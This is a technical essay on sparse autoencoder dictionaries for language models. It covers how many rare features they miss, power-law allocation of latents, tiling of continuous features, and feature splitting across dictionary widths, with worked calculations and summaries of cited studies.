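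1. A dictionary that resolved 13 million features has latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods.
2. Claude also knows about small coffee shops in the city and can answer questions about street intersections.
3. Each neighbourhood presumably has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks.
4. So there are probably at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary found, and the additional ones are correspondingly rarer.

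Olah offers a similar argument about people. Claude can describe who Olah is, but the dictionaries were nowhere near having a latent for him. He compares such features to dark matter in its original sense of matter that astronomers couldn't observe directly but whose influence they could see. On this view, dictionary learning has so far found only the more common features. Rare features might be the vast majority, although each matters less because it seldom comes up. Features below some level of rarity may be effectively impossible to find without a much more efficient method.

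The first premise is an observation about the dictionary, and the second is easy to check by asking Claude. The third is a guess at how many places San Francisco has. It seems reasonable, but the argument works only if Claude knows about most of those places, and a few correct answers about coffee shops don't show that it does.

Even if the argument works for San Francisco, it may not extend to the whole dictionary. Many latents respond to things like grammar, emotions or errors in code, and it isn't obvious that each of those has a hundred rarer features beneath it. If only a tenth of the 13 million latents do, there would be about 130 million additional features, and the total would be 11 times the size of the dictionary instead of 100 times. The multiplier could also be higher than a hundred for some subjects, and whole subjects may be missing from the dictionary.

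### Knowing about something without having a feature for it

The biggest gap in the argument is that Claude might represent a coffee shop without having a separate feature for it. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a model with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Together, these two features specify New York City, so the model would need no separate feature for it, just as the network with three colours and three shapes needs none for a blue square.

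A modest number of features can be combined to specify many things. A thousand features can form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. So a model could distinguish many coffee shops using features for neighbourhoods, kinds of business, names and so on, most of which it would need anyway.

To give a coffee shop's address, the network must also connect that combination of features with the address. This connection could be in the weights of later layers, without appearing as a separate direction in the layer that the dictionary describes, or it could be a feature in some other layer. We can't distinguish these possibilities by asking Claude for the address.

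GPT-2 small provides a clear example of information without a dedicated latent. The model first turns each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary into a separate vector, so it distinguishes them all at that point. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) examined earliest-layer latents that respond to just one token. Only 28% of these latents were for tokens outside the 10,000 most common, although such tokens make up about 80% of the vocabulary. Tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 accounted for 67%, and the thousand most common for 6%.

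*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* calls the middle band a "Goldilocks zone", on the view that rare tokens have to share capacity while very common words depend on context. The evidence is stronger for the claim about rare tokens. The middle band has nine times as many tokens as the top thousand, so a token in the middle band has, on average, only about 1.3 times as many single-token latents as one in the top thousand. It has about eleven times as many as a token in the rarest band. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) explains what may happen to the rare tokens: the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common tokens with similar meanings share one, because sharing gives the best reconstruction for a limited number of latents.

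Relations between concepts can also be hard to see in a dictionary. *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) studied words for states of water and the matching temperatures, which the language model represents as related. It compared the 20 most active latents for each concept in a dictionary of about 16,000. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" had none in common. "Ice" and its temperature shared one, a general latent for seasonal weather and winter clothing that also appeared for hail, snow, frost and sleet. Someone looking only at these latents would not have learned that the model connects boiling water with 100 °C. A larger dictionary might have a latent that shows the connection, but the model represents it either way.

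None of these cases proves that the features are absent. The biological weapons experiment shows that suitable training data can produce latents that were missing before, and the same might happen with coffee shops. But a new latent might only represent a combination of features, as a latent for blue squares would. Stronger evidence for a separate feature would be that the coffee shop's latent affects the model's answers in ways that the broader latents can't reproduce together. Without such evidence, the hundredfold figure is better read as a rough estimate of how many more things Claude has information about than of how many more features it has.

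### Features for memorized text

Olah suggests that a model may also have very rare "memorization features" that help it reproduce particular passages from its training data. There could be a huge number of these, each active only when its passage comes up.

Research on memorization gives some reason to expect networks to store rare material. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), Vitaly Feldman counts a training example's label as memorized if a network predicts it after training on the full dataset, but probably wouldn't if that example were removed. He argues that such memorization may be necessary for near-optimal accuracy when the data has a long tail, because there are too few examples of each rare kind to learn a general rule. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Zhang estimated how individual training examples affected accuracy on new ones, and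 found that memorization significantly improved accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

This makes it more plausible that networks hold a long tail of rarely used information, but the experiments measured predictions, not how the networks stored what they had memorized. A memorized passage might have its own feature, or the network might reproduce it using features and weights that it also uses for many other passages.

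If memorization features exist, current dictionaries would rarely have the training data to learn them. Suppose a feature is active only for a passage that appears once in a trillion tokens. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 dictionary on 40 billion tokens. If those were a random sample of similar text, the passage had only about a 4% chance of appearing in them.

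## How a power law of frequencies shapes what extra latents buy

The lookups in Claude 3 Sonnet showed that wider dictionaries reach rarer concepts, but not how many new features a given number of extra latents will find. Michaud and colleagues approach this with a simple mathematical model, in which training divides a fixed number of latents among the features. If every feature needs exactly one latent, doubling the width doubles the number of features found. But some common features might be able to use thousands or millions of latents each. Most of the extra latents in a wider dictionary could then go to features that a smaller one already had.

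### One latent per feature

The idea comes from research on why language models improve smoothly as they grow. In an earlier paper, *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed that networks learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, starting with the ones that are useful most often. If the frequencies of the quanta follow a power law, many small jumps in ability add up to a smooth curve. The researchers tested this on a toy dataset of 500 subtasks with power-law frequencies, and larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly from the most common to the rarest.

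Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, went further by letting a network devote different amounts of capacity to different pieces. Michaud and colleagues applied the same calculation to dictionaries, replacing capacity with latents and quanta with features.

Let $n_i$ be the number of latents that go to feature $i$, and $L_i(n_i)$ the average loss on that feature when it is present. A feature with frequency $p_i$ contributes $p_i L_i(n_i)$ to the total, so the problem is to

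$$\text{minimize} \;\; \sum_i p_i \, L_i(n_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

Adding up the losses like this requires each latent to respond to a single feature and the directions of different features to be perpendicular. The second condition can't hold exactly in a network with more features than dimensions. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real features break these assumptions, but make them to keep the problem solvable.

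The simplest case is a discrete feature, which is either absent or present at full strength. When the feature is present, the loss on it is 1 with no latent. With one latent, the dictionary reconstructs it perfectly, and the only remaining loss is the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. A second latent doesn't reduce the loss further. The first latent for feature $i$ therefore reduces the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, and the total loss is lowest when each of the $N$ most common features gets one latent. So $D(N) = N$, and the width test would show a straight line until the features ran out.

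The loss behaves differently from the count. If $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ with $\alpha$ above zero, the loss that wider dictionaries can still remove is

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{i>N} p_i \;\propto\; N^{-\alpha}$$

Each doubling of width cuts this by 29% when $\alpha = 0.5$ and by about 5% when $\alpha = 0.08$. The number of features found doubles in both cases.

This version of the model fits the finding that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, but it treats all features as equally strong. If some features change the activations much more than others, a rare, strong feature could get a latent before a common, weak one.

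### Features that can use many latents

Some features vary continuously. For example, a model may represent the day of the week as a position on a two-dimensional circle. To see how many latents one such feature could use, Michaud and colleagues trained small dictionaries only on points around a circle. Four latents are enough to reconstruct the circle if they point up, down, left and right. With 8 or 24 latents, training spread them around the circle so that each fired only on a short arc, and the loss was slightly lower. Covering a continuous feature with many small patches is called tiling.

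The saving comes from the sparsity penalty. Suppose a dictionary reconstructs every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly, using the two latents on either side of it. With 4 latents, the two responses add up to 1.27 on average. With 8 latents they add up to 1.05, and with 24 to 1.006. The sum can't fall below 1, so adding more latents for the circle soon saves very little.

Higher-dimensional spheres have much more surface to cover, and Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some of them was still falling at 10,000 latents. The loss fell roughly as $n^{-\beta}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05 for spheres of dimension 6 to 8, so doubling the latents cut the loss by only about 3%.

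Even such a small improvement can exceed the gain from discovering a rare feature. Suppose a feature of this kind occurs on one token in ten and already has a million latents. With $\beta = 0.05$, one more latent lowers the average loss by about 2.5 billionths. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for a discrete feature that occurs once in 400 million tokens would lower the loss by the same amount. Features rarer than that are not learned yet, because the next latent lowers the loss more if it goes to the common feature.

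Michaud and colleagues work out the general case by assuming that every feature has the loss curve $L(n) = n^{-\beta}$. At the best allocation, moving a latent from one feature to another can't lower the loss, so the gain from the last latent must be the same everywhere:

$$p_i \, \beta \, n_i^{-(1+\beta)} = \text{constant}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-\gamma}, \quad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}$$

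The common features get the most latents, and the dictionary stops discovering features at about the rank where $n_i$ falls to one. How this rank grows with $N$ depends on whether $\beta$ is larger or smaller than $\alpha$:

- If $\beta > \alpha$, each feature soon has as many latents as it can put to good use, and $D(N)$ grows in proportion to $N$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the dictionary finds about one feature for every four latents at any width. The loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$.
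- If $\beta < \alpha$, the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however wide the dictionary is. Then $D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, which grows more slowly than $N$, and the loss falls as $N^{-\beta}$.

Michaud and colleagues call the second case pathological. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the exponent is $1.05/1.5 = 0.7$, so a dictionary a hundred times as wide finds only about 25 times as many features. The most common feature takes about a third of the latents.

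A single continuous feature is enough to cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with $\alpha = 0.5$ in which the most common feature had a slowly falling loss curve and all the others were discrete. With 100 million latents, the dictionary found only 3 million features. A hand calculation that sets the gain from another tile equal to the gain from another discrete feature gives 2.9 million features for $\beta = 0.05$, with the remaining 97 million latents all going to the continuous feature. The share of latents that find something new falls from about 35% at a width of 10,000 to 11% at a million and 3% at 100 million.

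This simulation has an unlimited number of discrete features, but a researcher who saw $D(N)$ flattening might conclude that the dictionary had found nearly all of them. Counting alive latents would lead to the opposite error, since all 100 million latents are in use.

### Whether real dictionaries tile without limit

The spheres in these experiments were hollow, with every point the same distance from the centre. Real features probably also vary in intensity. In Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah argued that if a representation is linear in the mathematical sense, making a feature more intense should scale its vector up without changing its direction. Each point on a circle of weekdays then becomes a ray outward from zero.

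When Michaud and colleagues varied the distance from the centre between 0.5 and 2, the dictionaries stopped tiling. The loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension, probably because the latents formed a set of axes, with one latent for each axis's positive direction and one for its negative. Two types of dictionary gave similar results. They consider this probably the strongest argument that continuous features don't cause pathological scaling in practice.

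Geometry may explain why intensity makes such a difference. A latent fires when the activation vector reaches far enough along the latent's template. If all points are at distance 1 from the origin, a threshold of 0.9 picks out those within about 26 degrees of the template. At distance 2, the same latent fires on everything within 63 degrees, and at distance 0.5 it never fires. So one fixed threshold can't pick out a small patch at every intensity, whereas a set of axes with thresholds at zero works at any distance.

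Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of tiling in the Gemma Scope dictionaries. If thousands of latents cover one low-dimensional feature, each should have a neighbour pointing in almost the same direction. The latents had closer neighbours than random directions would, but few were extremely close. In some dictionaries, between 10 and 100 latents had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with their nearest neighbour. In a dictionary of about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of each such latent was dead, meaning it had never fired in over 250 million tokens. The surviving latents often responded to single digits or letters. Michaud and colleagues wonder if training had begun to tile something and then killed one latent of each close pair.

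By contrast, in a dictionary of 7,680 latents for the image model Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction had a very close neighbour. That might be tiling, or training might have produced duplicate latents, which the usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent.

The neighbour check would catch only very fine tiling. On a circle with 24 latents, adjacent latents are 15 degrees apart and have a cosine similarity of 0.966, just under the 0.97 mark. In more dimensions, many latents can be further apart than that.

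Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, give a stronger reason to doubt the check. They started with continuous features they could identify in advance in Llama 3.1 8B, such as colours, temperatures and days of the week. They took the three most relevant latents for each of these three features and tested which of five similarity measures would group the latents by feature. Cosine similarity between the latents' directions failed, while measures based on which latents fire together, or avoid firing together, worked best. So a dictionary could tile a feature with latents that the neighbour check would not connect.

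Bhalla and colleagues also found more latents per feature than the two-per-dimension result would suggest. They trained five types of dictionary on the same layer and, for each continuous feature, added latents one at a time to see how many it took to reconstruct the feature well. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the feature occupied. For the calendar-year feature, most of the dictionaries had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this overlapping, partly redundant arrangement dilution.

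Dilution means that the number of alive latents overstates the number of features, but this is a much weaker claim than pathological scaling. If each continuous feature used 50 latents at every width, the latent count would be too high by some factor, but $D(N)$ would still grow in proportion to $N$. Pathological scaling requires the number of latents per feature to keep rising as the dictionary widens. Bhalla and colleagues used dictionaries with 8 and 16 times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. That range is too narrow to test this, and they report averages over dictionaries.

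Reconstruction loss provides some indirect evidence. In the allocation model, the loss falls with the smaller of the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4, with 32 latents firing on each token, falls with an exponent of about 0.16, or 11% per doubling of width. If tiling with $\beta = 0.05$ dominated, the loss would fall by only about 3% per doubling. This counts against the most extreme version of the worry but doesn't rule it out, because the fitted curve also has a constant term, and a component that falls very slowly is hard to distinguish from a constant over the widths tested so far.

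### Estimating the exponent from latents

Whether tiling could cause problems also depends on $\alpha$, and hence on $s = 1 + \alpha$. The obvious way to estimate $s$ is to sort a dictionary's latents by how often they fire and measure the slope of frequency against rank on logarithmic axes. Michaud and colleagues did this for Gemma Scope, using the latents from rank 100 to rank 10,000, and found slopes of −0.74 in a dictionary of 16,000 latents and −0.57 in one of 32,000. They concluded that if latents correspond one-to-one with features, $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7.

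That conclusion doesn't follow from their own definition. They write the frequencies as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, so the slope of the plot is $-(1+\alpha)$. A slope of −0.74 gives

$$1 + \alpha = 0.74, \qquad \alpha = -0.26$$

and a slope of −0.57 gives $\alpha = -0.43$. For $\alpha$ to be between 0.5 and 0.7, the slopes would have to be between −1.5 and −1.7. The likeliest explanation is that the paper takes the size of the slope as $\alpha$ when it should be $1+\alpha$. This correction is an inference from the numbers and the definition in the paper, and Michaud and colleagues have not made it themselves.

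The correction matters because pathological scaling requires $\beta < \alpha$. Since $\beta$ is positive, a negative $\alpha$ rules this out. Taken at face value, the Gemma Scope slopes are evidence against pathological scaling, whereas an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7 with a $\beta$ of 0.05 would be evidence for it.

But the slopes are measured on latents, whose frequencies may differ from those of features, as Michaud and colleagues point out. Tiling can distort the curve. If a feature that occurs on one token in ten gets 1,000 latents that cover equal patches of it, the plot will show 1,000 latents that each fire about once in 10,000 tokens. This would flatten part of the curve even if the features' frequencies fell steeply.

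Other dictionaries give steeper slopes. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of about 16,000, 32,000 and 65,000 latents on an early layer of Gemma 2 2B. In the middle of the range, the firing frequencies fell with exponents between 1.00 and 1.20, and the wider dictionaries had slightly shallower slopes. The rarest latents fired less often than the power law predicts.

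Peter and Søgaard describe this drop as a general pattern across their dictionaries, which fits better with an effect that occurs at the end of any dictionary than with features running out. If features were running out, the drop should appear at the same rank in all three dictionaries. Peter and Søgaard also measured frequencies on only 100,000 tokens, so they had little information about latents that fire less than once in tens of thousands of tokens.

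If the curve bends downward, its slope depends on where one measures it. This may explain part of the disagreement between the two groups, and why Michaud and colleagues got a steeper slope for their smaller dictionary. Rank 10,000 is about 60% of the way through a dictionary of 16,000 latents but about 30% through one of 32,000, so the fit for the smaller dictionary includes more of the tail.

*Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on. Assigning these numbers by Zipf's law recovered over 10% more of the language model's performance than giving every latent the same number. This is good evidence that features are not all equally common. The result is little help in estimating the exponent, because the comparison was between Zipf's law and a flat distribution.

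### Estimating the exponent from thresholds and scaling laws

The thresholds that Templeton and colleagues measured give an estimate that doesn't rely on how often latents fire. In the discrete version of the allocation model, a dictionary with $N$ alive latents covers the features down to rank $N$. The rarest feature with a latent then has frequency

$$p_N \propto N^{-s}$$

The threshold fell about 12-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest, roughly in proportion to $1/N$, which would make $s$ about 1. It should have fallen about 42-fold if $s$ were 1.5, and only about fivefold if $s$ were 0.65. Templeton and colleagues don't estimate an exponent, so this too is an inference from their results.

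The estimate depends on each latent finding a new feature. In the pathological case, the dictionary covers fewer ranks than it has latents, and putting the slower growth of $D(N)$ into the formula for frequency gives

$$p_{D(N)} \propto \left(N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}\right)^{-(1+\alpha)} = N^{-(1+\beta)}$$

The $\alpha$ cancels out. With $\beta = 0.05$, a 12-fold increase in latents would lower the threshold about 14-fold, which the experiment couldn't have distinguished from 12-fold. So the thresholds are consistent with two possibilities. Either $s$ is about 1 and dictionaries find features in proportion to their width, or $s$ could be 1.5 or more and most of the extra latents go into tiling. The evidence against unlimited tiling makes the first more likely, but not certain.

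The quantization model gives another way to estimate $s$, if we assume that features have the same frequencies as quanta. Michaud, Liu and colleagues found that the loss of Pythia, a family of open language models, falls as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent of 0.083. In their model, this implies that the frequencies of quanta follow a power law with $s = 1.083$.

They then tried to observe the quanta directly. For 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, they calculated how each prediction would push the model's weights during training. Tokens that push the weights in similar ways probably rely on the same skill, so the researchers grouped them and ranked the groups by size. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, the sizes fell with a slope of about −1.24, which they consider uncertain by at least 0.2.

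*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) points out that if $s$ were exactly 1, the quantization model would give a language model's loss a scaling exponent of zero, which clearly disagrees with the observed scaling laws. A value of $s$ slightly above 1 avoids this problem, and the threshold experiment is too coarse to distinguish 1.08 from 1.

Brill uses percolation theory, the mathematics of how randomly linked points form clusters, to derive a value well above those researchers have measured in dictionaries or language models. For high-dimensional data at the point where one giant cluster is about to form, the theory gives $\alpha = 1$, so $s = 2$. This result describes clusters in an idealized dataset.

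| Evidence | What it measures | Value of s |
|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, corrected | Firing frequencies in two Gemma Scope dictionaries | 0.57 and 0.74 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Rarity of concepts that have latents in Claude 3 Sonnet | about 1, if latents don't tile |
| Peter and Søgaard | Firing frequencies in three dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 to 1.20 |
| Michaud, Liu and colleagues | Loss of Pythia models as they grow | 1.08 |
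| Michaud, Liu and colleagues | Sizes of groups of similar predictions | 1.24, give or take at least 0.2 |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss of GPT-4 dictionaries as they widen | 1.16 or more |
| Brill | Theory of clusters in data | 2 |

The value for Gao and colleagues comes from the allocation model, in which $\alpha$ can't be smaller than the exponent of the loss curve. Most of the measurements lie between 1 and 1.25, but they don't independently confirm one number, because some are of latents, some of concepts, and some of the skills of whole models. A value slightly above 1 seems the best guess, though the Gemma Scope slopes are a reason not to be confident in it.

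### The number of rare features and how often they fire

How much a dictionary misses depends on whether one counts features or their occurrences. Suppose a model has a billion features with $s = 1$, and a dictionary has found the 12 million most common. It has found 1.2% of the features. The share of all feature occurrences that it covers is

$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{12{,}000{,}000} 1/i}{\sum_{i=1}^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000} 1/i} \approx \frac{16.9}{21.3} \approx 79\%$$

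So the 988 million missing features make up only 21% of what happens in the model.

With $s = 1.5$, the gap is much larger. Suppose there are infinitely many features and a dictionary has found the million most common. The frequencies of all the features add up to 2.61 times the frequency of the most common one, while those of the missing features add up to only 0.002 times that frequency. The dictionary therefore misses infinitely many features, but they account for less than 0.1% of all feature occurrences.

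Coverage is very sensitive to $s$. The table gives the share of occurrences that the 12 million most common features would account for if there were a billion features in total.

| s | Share of features found | Share of occurrences covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 1.2% | 21% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 79% |
| 1.2 | 1.2% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 1.2% | 99.98% |

This all assumes that the power law holds from the very first rank, which it probably doesn't. No feature can be active on more than 100% of tokens, so with $s = 1.5$ a pure power law allows at most 2.6 active features per token on average. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had up to 300 active latents per token. If features are similarly active, the curve must be flatter for the most common features.

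For example, suppose 100 features occur on every token and the frequencies fall with $s = 1.5$ only after that. The average token then has 300 active features. Features beyond rank one million account for only 0.7% of occurrences, but that is about two active features per token that the dictionary lacks.

The list of features in this example is infinite, and the average is finite only because $s$ is above 1. The measured exponents are close to 1, where a small change in $s$ determines whether an infinite list is possible. With $s = 1$ and a billion features, a dictionary of the 12 million most common features misses 21% of occurrences. With $s = 1.08$ and infinitely many features, it misses 26%. The two dictionaries would look similar, even though one model has a billion features and the other has infinitely many.

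Measuring how often the known features occur could in principle distinguish these cases. If the most common feature is equally common in both, the feature at rank 12 million is 3.7 times as rare with $s = 1.08$ as with $s = 1$. But the measurement would have to be accurate to within a factor of about four over 12 million ranks, and splitting one feature among a few latents is enough to cause an error that large.

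## How much of a larger dictionary is new and how much is split

When a dictionary gets wider, an added latent may respond to something the smaller dictionary missed, or to a narrower part of something it already covered. Templeton and colleagues found both in Claude 3 Sonnet by comparing latents with similar directions across their three dictionaries. The dictionary with 1 million latents had one for San Francisco, the 4-million dictionary had two, and the 34-million dictionary had eleven narrower ones. Researchers call this feature splitting. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes.

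We can't tell from these examples which of the two is more common. The number of alive latents grew about elevenfold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. If every latent had split into eleven, as the San Francisco latent did, splitting alone would account for almost all of that growth. But San Francisco probably isn't typical, since it comes up in text far more often than most things that have a latent.

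### Inserting latents from one dictionary into another

Leask and colleagues developed a method called SAE stitching to sort the latents of a wider dictionary into these two kinds. They trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 latents to 98,304. To test a latent from a wider dictionary, they add it to a narrower one and leave everything else almost unchanged. The new reconstruction is approximately

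$$\hat{x}_{\text{new}} = \hat{x}_{\text{small}} + f_j(x)\, d_j$$

where $f_j(x)$ is the added latent's response and $d_j$ its direction. If the narrower dictionary had missed this information, the reconstruction error falls. If it already had the information, the sum now includes it twice, so the reconstruction overshoots and the error rises. Leask and colleagues call latents of the first kind novel and latents of the second kind reconstruction latents.

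The 1,536-latent dictionary has a latent for the phrase "make sure". The closest latent in the 768-latent dictionary responds to words like "suggest" and "note", and the two directions have a cosine similarity of only 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", with a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the two directions.

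Testing every combination of latents would take far too much computation, so the researchers use a shortcut. They find each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller dictionary, and count it as novel if this is below 0.7. Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a blog post on the method, give the counts for the step from 768 to 1,536 latents:

| Latents in the 1,536-latent dictionary | Lower the error when added | Raise the error when added | Total |
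|---|---|---|---|
| Novel (similarity up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 | 657 |
| Reconstruction (similarity above 0.7) | 281 | 598 | 879 |
| All | 909 | 627 | 1,536 |

By the cut-off, 43% of the latents are novel, although the post's summary gives 35%, which doesn't match its table. But 59% of the latents lower the error. The two figures differ mainly because 281 latents resemble an existing one and still lower the error. Some of these may represent new features, while others may just correct a direction that the smaller dictionary had learned imprecisely.

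The novel latents are unlikely to be mostly training noise. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width, only 6% of the latents lacked a match above 0.7 and would have counted as novel. Adding all 657 novel latents to the smaller dictionary also cut its error by almost 10%, about half of the 18% difference between it and the larger dictionary.

The reconstruction latents mostly help by representing the same information more sparsely. Leask and colleagues grouped them with the latents they resembled in the smaller dictionary, then replaced the smaller dictionary's latents in each group with the larger dictionary's. These swaps generally raised the reconstruction error but almost always reduced the number of latents active at once.

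### Whether the new share falls as dictionaries grow

If dictionaries were running out of new features to find, the novel share should fall as they get wider. Leask and colleagues plot the proportions for each pair of widths but don't list the values. A side project in the blog post allows a rough calculation.

Bussmann and Leask built a dictionary they call Frankenstein's SAE. They started with the 768-latent dictionary, went through the wider ones in order, and added each latent whose similarity to every latent already collected was below 0.7. They report collections of 1,425, 10,485 and 40,214 latents. The table is based on the assumption that the second collection drew on dictionaries up to 12,288 latents wide, the size they compare it with, and the third on those up to 49,152.

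| Dictionaries added | Latents they contain | Latents that counted as new | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 1,536 | 657 | 43% |
| 3,072 to 12,288 | 21,504 | 9,060 | 42% |
| 24,576 and 49,152 | 73,728 | 29,729 | 40% |

The share hardly changes. While the width of the largest dictionary grew 64-fold, the number of latents in the collection grew 52-fold. This is evidence that the number of distinct latents is not close to a limit, at least under this cut-off.

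Counting the new latents in successively wider dictionaries gives weaker evidence about features, because the resulting collection can include both a general latent from a narrow dictionary and the specific latents that replaced it in a wider one. This method also compares each dictionary only with earlier ones, so several near-duplicates from the same dictionary can all count as new.

### Why the cut-off matters

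Bussmann and Leask call their similarity threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 somewhat arbitrary, but it is roughly where added latents go from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it. Leask and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 for two dictionaries trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. A latent with a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as novel in GPT-2 and as a repeat in Gemma.

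He, Shu and colleagues (2024) say in *Llama Scope* that there is no principled threshold for deciding that two latents are neighbours. They compared dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 latents on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Starting from a latent for historical events that harmed humanity, they collected 36 similar latents, including 24 from the wider dictionary. All of them concerned things like wars, pandemics and natural disasters, yet the lowest similarity between any two was 0.28. This is still far above chance, since the closest pair among about 128,000 random directions had a similarity of only 0.10. Two clearly related latents can therefore have a similarity well below 0.7.

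A fixed cut-off has particular trouble with latents that split many ways. Suppose a general latent's direction is the average of the directions of $m$ narrower latents, and these are perpendicular to each other. Each narrower latent then has a cosine similarity to the general one of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}$$

If a latent splits into n equally weighted, orthogonal latents, each has a cosine similarity of 1/√n with the original. This is 0.71 for a two-way split, 0.58 for a three-way split and 0.30 for an eleven-way split. With a cut-off of 0.7, the two-way split would be recognized as a split, but all three latents of the three-way split would be counted as novel.

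Real splits are probably less extreme, because related latents tend to point in similar directions. If the eleven narrower latents had a similarity of 0.44 to each other, each would just reach 0.7 with the general one. There is some support for the averaging assumption. In the discussion under their post, Bussmann and Leask report that a single weekday latent in the 768-latent dictionary splits into separate latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent one, and that the weekday direction seems close to the average of the day directions.

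One could instead compare when latents fire. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse a measure that is high when two latents respond strongly to the same inputs:

$$\rho = \frac{\overline{u v}}{\sqrt{\overline{u^2} \cdot \overline{v^2}}}$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the responses of the two latents, and a bar means the average over inputs. If a latent splits into pieces that each fire on a separate part of its inputs at the original strength, the similarity between a piece and the original is the square root of the piece's share of the original's energy (its average squared response). For eleven pieces with equal shares, this is again 0.30, even if they all point in the same direction as the original. In that case, a cut-off of 0.7 on this measure would count all eleven as novel, while the same cut-off on the similarity of directions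 would count none.

Suvorikova and colleagues also prove that the two measures can give opposite results. Two latents can have the same direction and never fire together, or have perpendicular directions and always fire together. In practice, the measures often give similar results. When Leask and colleagues compared the GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 and 1,536 latents, the measures were closely related for pairs of latents with a directional similarity above 0.5.

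Suvorikova and colleagues spread each latent's energy over its counterparts in the other dictionary, giving more to those that fire on the same inputs, so they don't have to call each pair a match or not. In one pair of small dictionaries, a latent for words like "mom" and "dad" matched 99% of its energy to a single counterpart, but that energy made up only 55% of the counterpart's total. Their experiments use dictionaries of equal width, but on dictionaries of different widths the method could show partial overlaps that a cut-off hides.

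### Taking latents apart with a second dictionary

Some latents in the wider GPT-2 dictionaries resembled several latents in a narrower one, as a latent for blue squares would resemble latents for "blue" and "square". Leask and colleagues tested whether such latents are combinations by training a meta-SAE, a sparse autoencoder trained on another dictionary's decoder directions.

They took the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary and trained a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents of its own, called meta-latents. It rebuilds each direction $d_i$ from about four of them on average:

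$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k a_{ik}\, m_k$$

where $m_k$ is the direction of meta-latent $k$, $a_{ik}$ is how strongly it contributes, and $b$ is a constant offset. The direction of a latent for Albert Einstein, for example, breaks down into meta-latents for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

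To test whether a latent can be identified from its meta-latents, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the meta-latents' descriptions and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width. When the researchers replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE became only slightly worse. This suggests that many latents in wide dictionaries are partly made of pieces that narrower dictionaries already have.

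The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions, using about four meta-latents for each. As a rough comparison, the best four of 2,304 random directions would explain about 5% of a random vector in a space of this size. Some of the remaining 45% may be specific to Einstein or Android.

Even a perfect breakdown wouldn't show that GPT-2 has no separate feature for Einstein. A network could have such a feature and give it a direction close to those for scientists and German things, because text about Einstein calls for similar predictions. (Whether one should then count Einstein as a feature depends on whether features have to be indivisible.)

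### Whether a split reveals new features

A latent in a larger dictionary can repeat information from a smaller one and still represent a feature that had no separate latent there. Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio near the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. If Claude 3 Sonnet has separate features for such places, a general San Francisco latent merges them, and splitting it increases the number of features discovered. Otherwise, the narrower latents may only divide one feature by context.

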